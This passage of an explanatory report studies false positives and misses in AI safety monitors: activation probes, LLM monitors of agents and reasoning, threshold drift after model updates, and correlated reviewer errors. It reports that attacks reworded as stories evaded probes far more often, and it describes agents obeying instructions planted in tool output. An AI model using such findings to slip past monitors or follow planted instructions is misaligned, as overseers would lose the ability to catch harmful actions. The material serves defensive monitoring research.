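- ordinary coding requests, although they had chosen the thresholds on requests that weren't about coding
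- security questions that resemble attacks, such as one asking how the 2017 Equifax breach worked
- machine-written conversations about security that never become malicious
- coding requests padded with whole code repositories, averaging over 900,000 tokens

They also tested three Gemini models that were simply instructed to classify the prompts. The table shows the false positive rates. The "selected probe", which the team chose for further experiments, computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

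| Classifier | Coding requests | Security questions | Security conversations | Very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |
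| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 0.2% |

The two linear probes are trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. The first averages the scores of all tokens. The second keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the latest token, and uses the highest value that average reaches. The false positive rate on harmless conversations was 8% for the first probe and 75% for the second, but the first missed far more attacks, as the next table shows.

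| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in conversations missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks retold as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 27.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
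| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 33.9% |

On ordinary requests, the selected probe was nearly as good as the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost. Sending Flash the roughly 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. On harmless security questions, the probe had a lower FPR than Flash and the same FPR as Pro. The differences for conversations are less reliable because the test probably had only 61 harmless conversations, since every percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/61. If so, the selected probe flagged seven and Flash flagged twelve, a gap that chance could easily produce.

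The low FPRs on coding requests are weak evidence that unfamiliar text doesn't by itself cause many false positives, because the requests came from a different Google product than the ordinary traffic in the training data. Topic mattered much more. Every classifier in the table had an FPR at least nine times as high on security questions as on coding requests. The team partly accepted this when it chose the thresholds, weighting a false positive on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question.

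The stories are the closest thing in the study to a change of style. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a narrative that contained the same request, and the share the selected probe missed rose from 8.6% to 42.5%. The share Flash missed also more than doubled. So form can greatly lower the scores of harmful text, at least when a model chooses the form as a disguise. The study had no matching set of harmless stories, so it doesn't show whether fiction writers get more false positives. It also didn't test dialect, a change of language or clipped writing.

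### When the model changes and the threshold stays

A probe depends on one model's activations, so updating the model can change every score even if users write as before. Shire and Kim measured this on 16 updates of public language models. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same prompts through the updated model and scored them with the original probe and threshold.

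Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, so there were 18 comparisons in total. The FPR at least doubled in ten of them, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The table gives five examples.

| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | Recall before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
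| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, chat versions | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Tülu 3, last stage of training | 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The reported ratio of 17.4 is higher than the ratio of these averages because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) The AUC fell by only 0.006, which was the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. Scores keep their ranking when they all rise together, as in the earlier normal-curve example. In the last row, the scores fell, and the probe went from missing about a quarter of harmful prompts to missing nearly two thirds.

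Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with a model that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. It predicts each prompt's new score as

new score = new mean + (old score − old mean) × (new standard deviation / old standard deviation)

Suppose harmless prompts used to score −4 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is −0.5. A prompt that scored −1, two standard deviations above the mean, passed. If the update moves the mean to −3 and the standard deviation to 1.8, the formula gives the same prompt a score of −3 + 2 × 1.8 = 0.6, and the probe flags it. If only the mean had moved, the prompt would score 0, which is still above the threshold.

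Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second group of updates before scoring it. The formula then gave the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. Many of those were easy because the FPR had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the formula succeeded in 77%, while a version that ignored the change in spread succeeded in 41%, so the change in spread matters too. The formula uses the updated model's scores for the same prompts, so it can explain a change in FPR but can't forecast one.

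An operator can also use the mean and spread to check whether a model update has changed the FPR. The operator scores a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and estimates the new FPR from a normal curve. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, this check caught 91.8% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, while a rule based on changes in AUC caught 1.9%. The check gave a false alarm in about 10% of the other cases.

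The same check could be used for style, although Shire and Kim didn't try it. An operator would compare the scores of harmless messages in a dialect with those of the messages used to set the threshold. This check needs no harmful examples in the dialect, which are much harder to collect. But it would only estimate the FPR, so the operator might not notice if the probe missed harmful requests written in that dialect.

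The study also shows that a shift in activations can disrupt a probe even when only a small part of the shift lies along the probe's weights. Shire and Kim trained copies of one model on three collections of examples and measured how the activations for harmless prompts moved. After brief training on one safety-oriented collection, the shift was almost perpendicular to the probe's weights, with a cosine of 0.04, but it was so large that the FPR missed its target by a factor of about ten in a typical layer. After equally brief training on general instructions, the typical factor was about 1.6. A change of style could likewise move activations mostly perpendicular to the probe's weights and still change its score substantially.

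In three updates, the model's developer also changed the standard text or formatting placed around the user's message. Among 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process, the share flagged rose by factors of 2.4, 5.2 and 10.4 after these updates. In four later training steps that kept the same format, the factors were between 1.0 and 1.1. But one other update with an unchanged format had a factor of 2.2, and the three format changes coincided with changes to the model, so Shire and Kim can't say how much the format contributed.

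Their results show what would happen if a company kept the same threshold when it updated a model, but they don't claim that any company does this. The effect was milder at a less strict threshold. With a target FPR of 5%, the actual FPR at least doubled in five of the 18 comparisons.

### What a probe's alarm on an agent means

An agent may act dozens of times during one task, and a monitor can raise an alarm each time. Gao points out that the false positive rate per action is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks will be interrupted. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 22.6% of harmless tasks with five actions, 40.1% with ten, and 64.2% with twenty.

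Errors caused by style wouldn't be independent. Suppose a probe flags every action in 5% of tasks, because of the way those users write, and nothing in the others. The false positive rate is then 5% both per action and per task, much lower than the 40.1% per task for independent errors. But if those users write the same way every day, the probe will interrupt them every time, and trying again won't help. Two probes with the same average rate can therefore distribute their false positives very differently among users.

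An alarm also means different things in different systems. In Gao's four tests, the probes predicted whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse it, whether an agent would obey instructions planted in its tools' output, and whether an agent would fail its task. None of these is the same as an agent having bad intentions. Gao adds that activations are computed from the text, so an ideal reader with the same text and a copy of the model could work out anything a probe reveals. A probe's advantage is that it may extract the information with fewer resources or less effort.

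In the test with planted instructions, that advantage was small. A text-based monitor had an AUC of 0.79, and a probe on the last token before the agent acted had 0.80. At thresholds meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, each caught only two of the 38 harmful cases. The text-based monitor raised two false alarms in 75 harmless cases, a rate of 2.7%. Both came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, where the rate was 14.3%. Two errors are far too few to show that writing style was the cause. People often write informally in Slack, but the Slack tasks also involved different tools and topics.

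A false positive rate of zero can be equally uninformative. For agents that work in a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% target. The procedure therefore switched the alarm off, so the probe raised no false alarms only because it couldn't raise any alarms.

### Language models that check reasoning and actions

A language-model monitor can consider more context than a small probe and can explain its verdict. Its false positive rate depends heavily on what it is told to look for. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks another model's reasoning step by step as the model writes it. The monitor's instructions describe nine kinds of fault, including logical fallacies, calculation errors, endless loops and premature conclusions, and contain rules meant to prevent false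 alarms when a model is only exploring ideas.

Gemini 3 Flash, used as the monitor, wrongly flagged two of 193 correct reasoning chains (1.04%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as about 3.7%. Removing the list of faults from the instructions left the false positive rate at 1.04% but made the monitor much worse at locating errors. A smaller model trained to score steps in mathematical reasoning flagged seven of the 193 chains (3.6%). GPT-4o, with instructions from earlier work that told it to check factual consistency, flagged 163 (84.5%). Both the model and the instructions differed in the GPT-4o test, so either could explain the higher rate.

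These monitors look for mistakes in reasoning, not harm. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent are closer to a test of harm detection, and they come from real use. The final false positive rate of 0.4%, described earlier, is per action, so Gao's point applies. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 50 checked actions would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that uses both kinds of monitor to watch the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response. If each layer passes on only what it flags, several layers must wrongly flag a harmless action before it reaches a person. This protects users well from false alarms if the layers'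 mistakes are unrelated, but less well if unfamiliar writing causes several of them to make the same mistake.

Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so developers can estimate false positives by having people check a sample of what the monitor flagged. Misses are harder to count because they are rare and nobody has labelled them. IT Brief Australia, covering an earlier OpenAI description of its monitoring, reported that the company couldn't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour it misses in open-ended real traffic. A low false positive rate from live use is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

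### Unusual style in reasoning, code and instructions

Style can affect these monitors in several ways, most concretely through formatting. Wang and colleagues' monitor treats a blank line as the end of a reasoning step. One model got stuck in a loop without leaving a blank line, so the monitor received the whole loop as one step. It detected the loop but used up its output limit quoting the text, and saved no time. If a model leaves many blank lines, the monitor checks fragments of a thought separately, which takes more compute and may give it more chances to raise a false alarm.

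Some of the faults listed in the monitor's instructions also resemble writing styles. One problem in the study involves a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. A model might explain each subtraction or just write "60 − 20 − 15 = 25". The short version is correct, but a monitor told to look for conclusions without supporting steps might flag it. Similarly, a model that double-checks its work in a hesitant, repetitive way could seem to be stuck in a loop.

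A user's writing can matter even when the monitor is watching an agent. Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages, presumably because an action such as deleting files may be fine if the user asked for it. If someone types "old branches, clean" or mixes two languages, the monitor may have more trouble determining what they authorised. Part of the problem would be missing content rather than style, since a short instruction can be ambiguous.

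None of these studies changed only the style of an agent's reasoning, its code or the user's instructions. The closest evidence comes from language models that judged toxicity. Faisal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 raised its toxicity ratings of translated harmless sentences much less often than a small model did. This suggests that stronger monitors may be less affected by unusual style, but rating a sentence is much simpler than following an agent's work.

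A paired experiment could test this directly:

1. Collect 1,000 harmless agent runs and a few hundred harmful ones, with the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and its commands.
2. Rewrite the reasoning as clipped notes, in another language, and in a mixture of two languages. Also make a plain paraphrase in standard English, to measure the effect of rewriting itself.
3. Rewrite the users' messages in the same styles in a separate test, so that the two effects don't mix.
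4. Have people who know the languages check that each version keeps the same facts, steps and permissions.
5. Run the monitor twice on every version with the same instructions and threshold, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same text.
6. Count the harmless runs whose verdict changed in each direction, and compare recall on the harmful ones.

Code is the easiest place to start testing, because a computer can help check that a rewrite hasn't changed what the code does. On Linux, for example, "rm -r build" and "rm --recursive build" delete the same folder. Researchers could also rename variables, remove comments or change the layout of a program, then run the same tests on both versions. A monitor that flags only one version is reacting to form. Removing comments needs a separate comparison, because they can contain real evidence about a program's purpose.

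The number of runs matters because false positives are rare. If an unusual style raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3%, the monitor might flag only the restyled version in 25 of 1,000 pairs and only the original in five. If style had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 experiments. With 193 pairs, the counts would be about five and one, and a split that uneven would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

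For an activation probe, the researchers could also record how much each style changes the average and spread of the scores. This would help them tell a misplaced threshold from a probe that ranks the runs poorly.

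## What uneven false positives do to large monitoring systems

Error rates are shares, but the people who run a service have to deal with numbers of flags. Take a service that handles a million items a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90%. Ordinary text makes up 95% of the items and has an FPR of 0.1%. The other 5% is in an unusual style and has an FPR of 2%. If harm is equally common in both kinds of text and the monitor catches it equally often, an average day looks like this:

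| | Ordinary text | Unusual text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful items | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 85.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| False flags | 950 | 1,000 | 1,950 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

Just over half of the false flags come from the unusual 5% of text. Overall, about one flag in 23 is correct, but on unusual text only one in 220 is. A report that gave only the average false positive rate, 0.2%, would make the monitor look excellent.

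Precision is this low because harm is so rare. If h is the share of items that are harmful, then

precision = (recall × h) / (recall × h + FPR × (1 − h))

With the same recall and average FPR, precision would be 99.8% on a test set that was half harmful and 82% if one item in 100 were harmful. It falls to 4.4% when one item in 10,000 is harmful. Tuzhykov notes that this base-rate problem has long been known in intrusion detection, where attacks are also a tiny share of events.

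A twentyfold gap in FPR is larger than most of the dialect effects described earlier. In the image-prompt experiment by Kim and colleagues, the largest increase was from 15.6% to 43.8%, less than threefold. With a threefold gap, the service would have about 1,100 false flags a day, 14% of them on unusual text. But the filter in that experiment had a loose threshold. Under the earlier normal-curve model, the same shift in scores would raise an FPR of 0.1% to about 1.3%, or about thirteenfold.

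### A second reviewer

Many services have a second reviewer, human or machine, reread whatever the first monitor flags. Suppose this reviewer clears 95% of the false flags and keeps all the correct ones. About 98 false flags remain, and precision rises to 48%. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers language models that probe computer systems for weaknesses, this gain depends on the two stages making their mistakes independently. Their false positive rates then multiply, so 0.195% becomes about 0.01%.

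Now suppose the second reviewer shares the first monitor's shortcut and clears only half of the false flags on unusual text. About 550 false flags remain, 500 of them on unusual text, and precision is 14%. The FPR is now 1% on unusual text and 0.005% on ordinary text, so the second stage has raised the ratio between them from 20 to 200. An operator who saw total false flags fall from 1,950 to 550 could easily think the second stage was working well for both groups.

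Stages can share a shortcut because they learned from the same examples or started from the same pre-trained language model. *Agentic Security* warns that two stages that use the same model family but different instructions tend to fail on the same inputs.

Two monitors can also flag the same harmless item for unrelated reasons if both have a high FPR on the same group. Suppose each has an FPR of 0.1% on ordinary text and 2% on unusual text, and their mistakes are independent within each group. An operator who multiplied the two average rates would expect both monitors to flag the same harmless item about four times a day. They would actually do so about 21 times a day, and 20 of those items would be in the unusual style.

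### How often automated reviewers make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one shared error would be expected.

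Kohli summarised the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected from independent votes. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the errors were wrong choices of "contradiction", which suggests a common bias.

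Other studies found similar overlap in errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for online shopping, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. Choosing a second reviewer from another company therefore helps but doesn't guarantee independence.

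These models were judging meaning or quality, often on items that people also find hard. The evidence on false positives is more encouraging. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI-text detectors, an open version of the trained classifier Pangram and the perplexity-based Binoculars, on 1.77 million web pages. The pages dated from before 2022, so almost every flag would be a false positive. The detectors had 5,278 flagged pages in common, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent.

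A second detector can help catch false positives even if it comes from the same developer. In a smaller sample of the old pages, the open Pangram model flagged 1,593, and the company's commercial detector flagged none of them. The two detectors' misses on machine-written text were much more correlated, at 0.43 on one benchmark. An operator therefore has to measure shared false positives and shared misses separately.

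*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) also found that when five language models searched records of computer activity for attacks, a majority of them rarely made the same false accusation. None of these studies compared unusual writing with ordinary writing, so they don't show how realistic it is to assume that a second reviewer clears only half of the false flags on unusual text.

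Human reviewers can make the same mistakes as a monitor, for example by misreading the same phrases in a dialect they don't know. They may also clear a smaller share of false flags when the monitor's threshold for flagging is stricter. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), volunteers examined pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. They caught a smaller share of these errors at stricter thresholds, probably because the remaining pairs looked more alike. A reviewer who catches 95% of false flags at one threshold may therefore not do so at another.

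### How far real systems overrun a target

*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an organisation sets up a phishing detector using somebody else's email. Organisations often do this because privacy rules make it hard to collect and label their own legitimate mail. The researchers trained detectors on known phishing emails and an older public collection of legitimate mail, set thresholds for a false positive rate of 1%, and tested the detectors on a collection from 2025.

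| Source of legitimate mail for training and calibration | Word-based classifier: FPR | Embedding classifier: FPR | CyberCane: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin (2002) | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| CEAS (2008) | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam (an academic mailing list) | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

CyberCane is the researchers' own detector, which scores an email by its resemblance to known phishing. With SpamAssassin, the two conventional classifiers exceeded the target about twentyfold, the same factor as in the worked example. At that rate, a hospital that received 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Setting the threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the calibration sample still left FPRs of 13.6% and 8.9%.

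The conventional classifiers still did well at ranking phishing above legitimate mail, so the main problem was the threshold. They exceeded stricter false positive targets by larger factors. At the strictest targets the calibration samples could support, between 0.28% and 0.43%, the better of the two classifiers had a false positive rate 15 to 151 times its target, depending on the source of the mail.

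Style may have contributed to the overrun, because language models had rewritten about three quarters of the 2025 emails, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Hakim and colleagues kept the phishing emails the same and changed only which older collection supplied the legitimate mail, the better classifier exceeded the target in four of six combinations, with FPRs from 7.6% to 58.4%. The collections differed in topic, period and kind of sender as well as style. Classifiers calibrated on CEAS, the broadest of the three, stayed within the target on both of the others.

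The direction of the shift also matters. Detectors trained and calibrated on the 2025 mail had average FPRs of at most 0.9% on the older collections, so a shift doesn't always increase false positives. Operators still can't safely assume that a particular shift won't increase them.

Visokay and colleagues found a similar overrun on web pages. They set the open Pangram model's threshold for a 1% FPR on a benchmark of English text. On pages from before 2022, its FPR was 4.5% for pages only in English and 28.5% for pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered within particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than to bilingual writing. Multilingual sites may have more menus and repeated notices.

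### Measuring small error rates

To show with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 harmless items with no false positives (0.999 to the power 2,995 is just under 5%). The same calculation gave a minimum of 299 samples for a 1% target. As a quick rule, zero errors in n items allow a true rate of up to about 3/n at that confidence level.

A test with no false positives can still leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. Tuzhykov's test had none in three of its six English categories, each with about 115 harmless messages, but the true rate could still have been as high as 3.2%. If one message in 100 were harmful, precision in those categories could be as low as 20%, allowing for uncertainty in recall as well.

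The 3,000 items must all be in the style the operator wants to check. In the worked example, a random sample would need about 60,000 harmless items to include 3,000 in the unusual style. The 3,000 items must also be reasonably independent of each other. In the phishing study, each email appeared in four versions, and accounting for this made the margins of error about twice as wide, roughly as if the study had used a quarter as many emails.

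Finding a large problem is much easier. If the FPR on unusual text is 2%, a sample of 200 harmless items has a 91% chance of producing at least two false positives. If the rate is 0.1%, that chance is under 2%. A small test can therefore reveal a twentyfold gap, even though it can't show that a monitor is safe for people who write unusually.

Checking only the average FPR would probably miss the gap. A random sample of 10,000 harmless items would produce about 20 false positives, ten of them from the unusual style. Nobody would notice the pattern without recording each text's style. Smaller groups are even easier to miss. If one item in 1,000 were in a style with an FPR of 20%, the service would wrongly flag 200 of that group's 1,000 items every day. With an FPR of 0.1% on everything else, the average would rise only to 0.12%.

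An operator can also compare false positive rates (FPRs) using the flags that reviewers have already judged false. If unusual text makes up 5% of traffic and 51% of false flags, its FPR is about 20 times that of ordinary text. The operator has to estimate how common each style is, but nobody has to check thousands of items that the monitor passed.

Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem, because chance alone makes some groups' error rates look high. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest measured rates.

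| Groups compared | 100 cases per group | 400 cases per group | 800 cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Even if a monitor treated ten groups of 100 cases the same, the worst-served group would seem to have an error rate nine points higher than the best-served one, because the comparison selects the groups whose error rates happened to be highest and lowest. Chance could likewise explain the gaps between languages for two of the guard models tested earlier.

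The bootstrap, which calculates margins of error by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can never be negative, so in the simulations the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was ten points, they included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

A better check is to shuffle the outcomes among the groups many times, keeping each group's size the same, and see how large a gap in error rates appears by chance. Keeping related cases together in the shuffle, such as several texts by one author, also accounts for their similarity. At a base error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group with a rate ten points higher. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 cases per group.

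### Costs to reviewers and to the people flagged

In the worked example, reviewers would have to read 2,040 flags a day. At two minutes each, that is 68 hours of work, enough for between eight and nine full-time reviewers. If unusual text had the same FPR as ordinary text, reviewing the flags would take 36 hours. A good automated second stage would leave reviewers about six hours of work, while one that relied on the same shortcut as the first monitor would leave about 21.

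False flags can also make reviewers less careful. Without the second stage, someone who read 200 flags a day would see about nine correct ones, but a correct one on unusual text only about every two days. Reviewers might reasonably start clearing flags on unusual text after a glance, and they would then miss some of the rare harmful items.

How much false positives harm users depends on how often they write and what a flag leads to. If errors were independent, a person who sent 20 harmless messages a day in the unusual style would be flagged at least once on one day in three, compared with one day in fifty for an ordinary writer. If particular writing habits caused the errors, the same people would be flagged repeatedly, as in the earlier example of agents.

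A single flag can have serious consequences. Simbarashe Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean author, won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026. *The Atlantic* then reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of his story as AI-generated. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (NPR, 2026) reports that the prize's organisers spent a month examining drafts and timestamps and established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that they also interviewed him and let the award stand. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the detector.

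*The Atlantic* defended its article partly by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners' stories as human. By the calculation above, the FPR for such stories could still be as high as about 11%. Larger tests of Pangram found much lower rates. For example, the commercial version flagged two of the 20,100 old web pages that Visokay and colleagues checked. But a low average rate doesn't show whether a given flag is correct. The drafts were better evidence because they didn't depend on the style of the finished story.

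The case doesn't show that Pangram penalises African English. Nobody has established which features caused the flag, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram found no false positives on non-native English. NPR also notes that all the authors accused in this year's literary scandals were nonwhite. That could happen even with an unbiased detector if people check nonwhite authors' work more often.

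An accusation can also change how someone writes. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw describes losing a possible job after detectors flagged her sample. The client says the flag wasn't the deciding factor. McGraw now avoids dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping her writing will look more human.

### Raising the threshold for everyone

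The simplest response to too many false flags is to raise the threshold. Suppose scores in the worked example follow normal curves with equal spread, and the unusual style raises the scores of harmless and harmful text by the same amount. To cut the FPR on unusual text from 2% to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold by about one standard deviation. False flags would fall from 1,950 to about 70 a day, but recall on ordinary text would fall from 90% to 60%.

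The service would then miss about 39 harmful items a day instead of about ten. For each additional miss, it would falsely flag roughly 65 fewer harmless items. That trade might be good for a spam filter but terrible for a monitor that looks for help with weapons. The change also wouldn't make the system fair, because the FPR on ordinary text would fall to about 0.002%, leaving unusual text over 50 times as likely to be falsely flagged, up from 20 times.

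Hakim and colleagues measured a similar loss with real email. Raising CyberCane's threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the SpamAssassin calibration sample cut its FPR from 5.4% to 1.2% and its recall from 86.4% to 77.3%. A large language model given the same emails started with an FPR of 0.7% and a recall of 56.4%, which the stricter threshold cut to 0.2% and 22.5%.

Retraining a monitor to be more lenient can also make it miss more harmful items. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model that checks AI replies. Relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe, without adding similar unsafe ones, halved the model's FPR but lowered its recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. In the worked example, the same change would remove about 975 false flags a day and let 17 more harmful items through.

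## Remedies that have been tested

Raising the threshold for all text and training a monitor to be more lenient both reduce false positives, but they also let more harm through. Targeted remedies change the training data, the threshold for one kind of text, the text itself, or the system that gives the final verdict. Researchers have tested several of these, but seldom on dialect.

### Dialect in the training data

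After auditing filters for image prompts, Kim and colleagues retrained a classifier with NSFW-T's design on their own prompts. They put each prompt and its five dialect versions in the same set, either training or test. They kept the training set the same size and varied its share of standard English. For each share, they trained the classifier ten times from different random starting points. The table gives the average gap in FPR between a dialect and standard English, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

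| Standard English in training | Ordinary training | Group-balanced batches | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 ± 7.4 | – | – |
| 99.5% | 5.2 ± 6.8 | 3.0 ± 5.6 | 2.9 ± 5.9 |
| 99% | 0.12 ± 0.25 | 0.06 ± 0.15 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| One sixth (equal shares) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | – | – |

A classifier learns from small batches of examples, adjusting its weights after each one. If 99.5% of the prompts are in standard English, only about one in nine random batches of 24 contains any dialect prompts. Group-balanced sampling divides the prompts into 12 groups, harmful and harmless for each of six varieties of English (standard English and five dialects), and draws equally from each group. A batch of 24 then has about 20 dialect prompts. This adds no new text, so the classifier trains on the same few dialect prompts many times.

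The worst-group objective also changes what training minimises, from the average error across all examples to the error of whichever group is doing worst. If the average error is 0.1 on standard English and 0.9 on dialect, and 99.5% of the examples are standard English, the overall average is 0.104. Cutting the dialect error to 0.1 would lower that average by only 0.004. Under the worst-group objective, the error to minimise would be 0.9, so training would concentrate on dialect. Kim and colleagues combined this objective with balanced batches.

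The paper attributes most of the improvement at 99.5% to the balanced batches, but the evidence for any improvement is weak because the runs varied so much. The 2.2-point difference between ordinary and balanced batches is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.8 points if the runs are independent.

The benefit of adding dialect text is much clearer. About 42 dialect prompts (1% of a training set of roughly 4,150, or eight per dialect) removed nearly all of the gap. On this test, a classifier didn't need fully balanced data, which Kim and colleagues consider impractical for many dialects. Adding dialect text also didn't visibly increase missed harm, since average recall on dialect stayed within 0.1 points of recall on standard English in every version.

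However, the test was easy. With balanced data, the retrained classifier was almost 100% accurate, while the original NSFW-T missed 28% of the harmful standard English prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. Real speakers' writing varies more, so eight examples of it might help much less.

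An older approach, described in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), trains a classifier to recognise hate speech without relying on the writer's dialect. On African American English tweets that the researchers presumed harmless, it reduced the share flagged as abusive by 2.2 percentage points and the share flagged as hateful by 0.5. It brought no reduction on another collection of tweets, whose labels may be inaccurate because the annotators lacked context. Neither this method nor balanced data can correct wrong labels.

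### Harmless examples that resemble attacks

A common remedy for filters that flag harmless text because of its topic is to add harmless text on that topic to the training data. Shire and Kim tried this with their prompt-injection filters. They added 419 harmless prompts with security language to a training set of about 27,000, then retrained two filters five times each. The table includes F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

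| | DeBERTa: before | DeBERTa: after | DistilBERT: before | DistilBERT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, purpose-written security prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR, real security prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, ordinary test set | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| F1, medical, legal, financial and code prompts | 96.0% | 94.7% | 88.9% | 86.2% |

The added examples nearly eliminated false positives on purpose-written prompts, which resembled them. On real prompts, DeBERTa's false positive rate barely changed, and DistilBERT's seven-point fall could be due to chance. The rate on real prompts also showed no consistent trend as the number of added examples increased from 100 to 419. The filters had probably learned to recognise how the researchers write harmless security prompts.

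F1 did not change on ordinary text, which suggests that the remedy caused few extra missed attacks there. The fall in F1 on specialist text could come from missed attacks, false positives or both.

Shire and Kim didn't test harmless examples drawn from the same sources as the real prompts. An operator could collect such examples from flags that reviewers have judged false. It would be wise to add harmful examples on the same topics, since relabelling borderline replies as safe without adding them lowered the HaloGuard model's recall by 17 points.

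Another tested remedy is temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident classifiers that divides the log odds of every score by a constant. The best constant for DeBERTa was about 2. With that constant, the estimated chance that a harmless prompt with log odds of 4 is an attack drops from 98% to 88%, still above a 50% threshold. The scaling roughly halved the mismatch between the filter's confidence and its accuracy, but it didn't remove any false positives.

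### Local calibration and a common script

Ozaman made repairs one at a time to the fine-tuned mDeBERTa detector for Kazakh, so the results show what each repair contributed:

1. Reset the threshold to flag 1% of 391 human passages that the detector had not been trained on.
2. Convert Latin-script text to Cyrillic before scoring it, and replace Latin look-alike letters.
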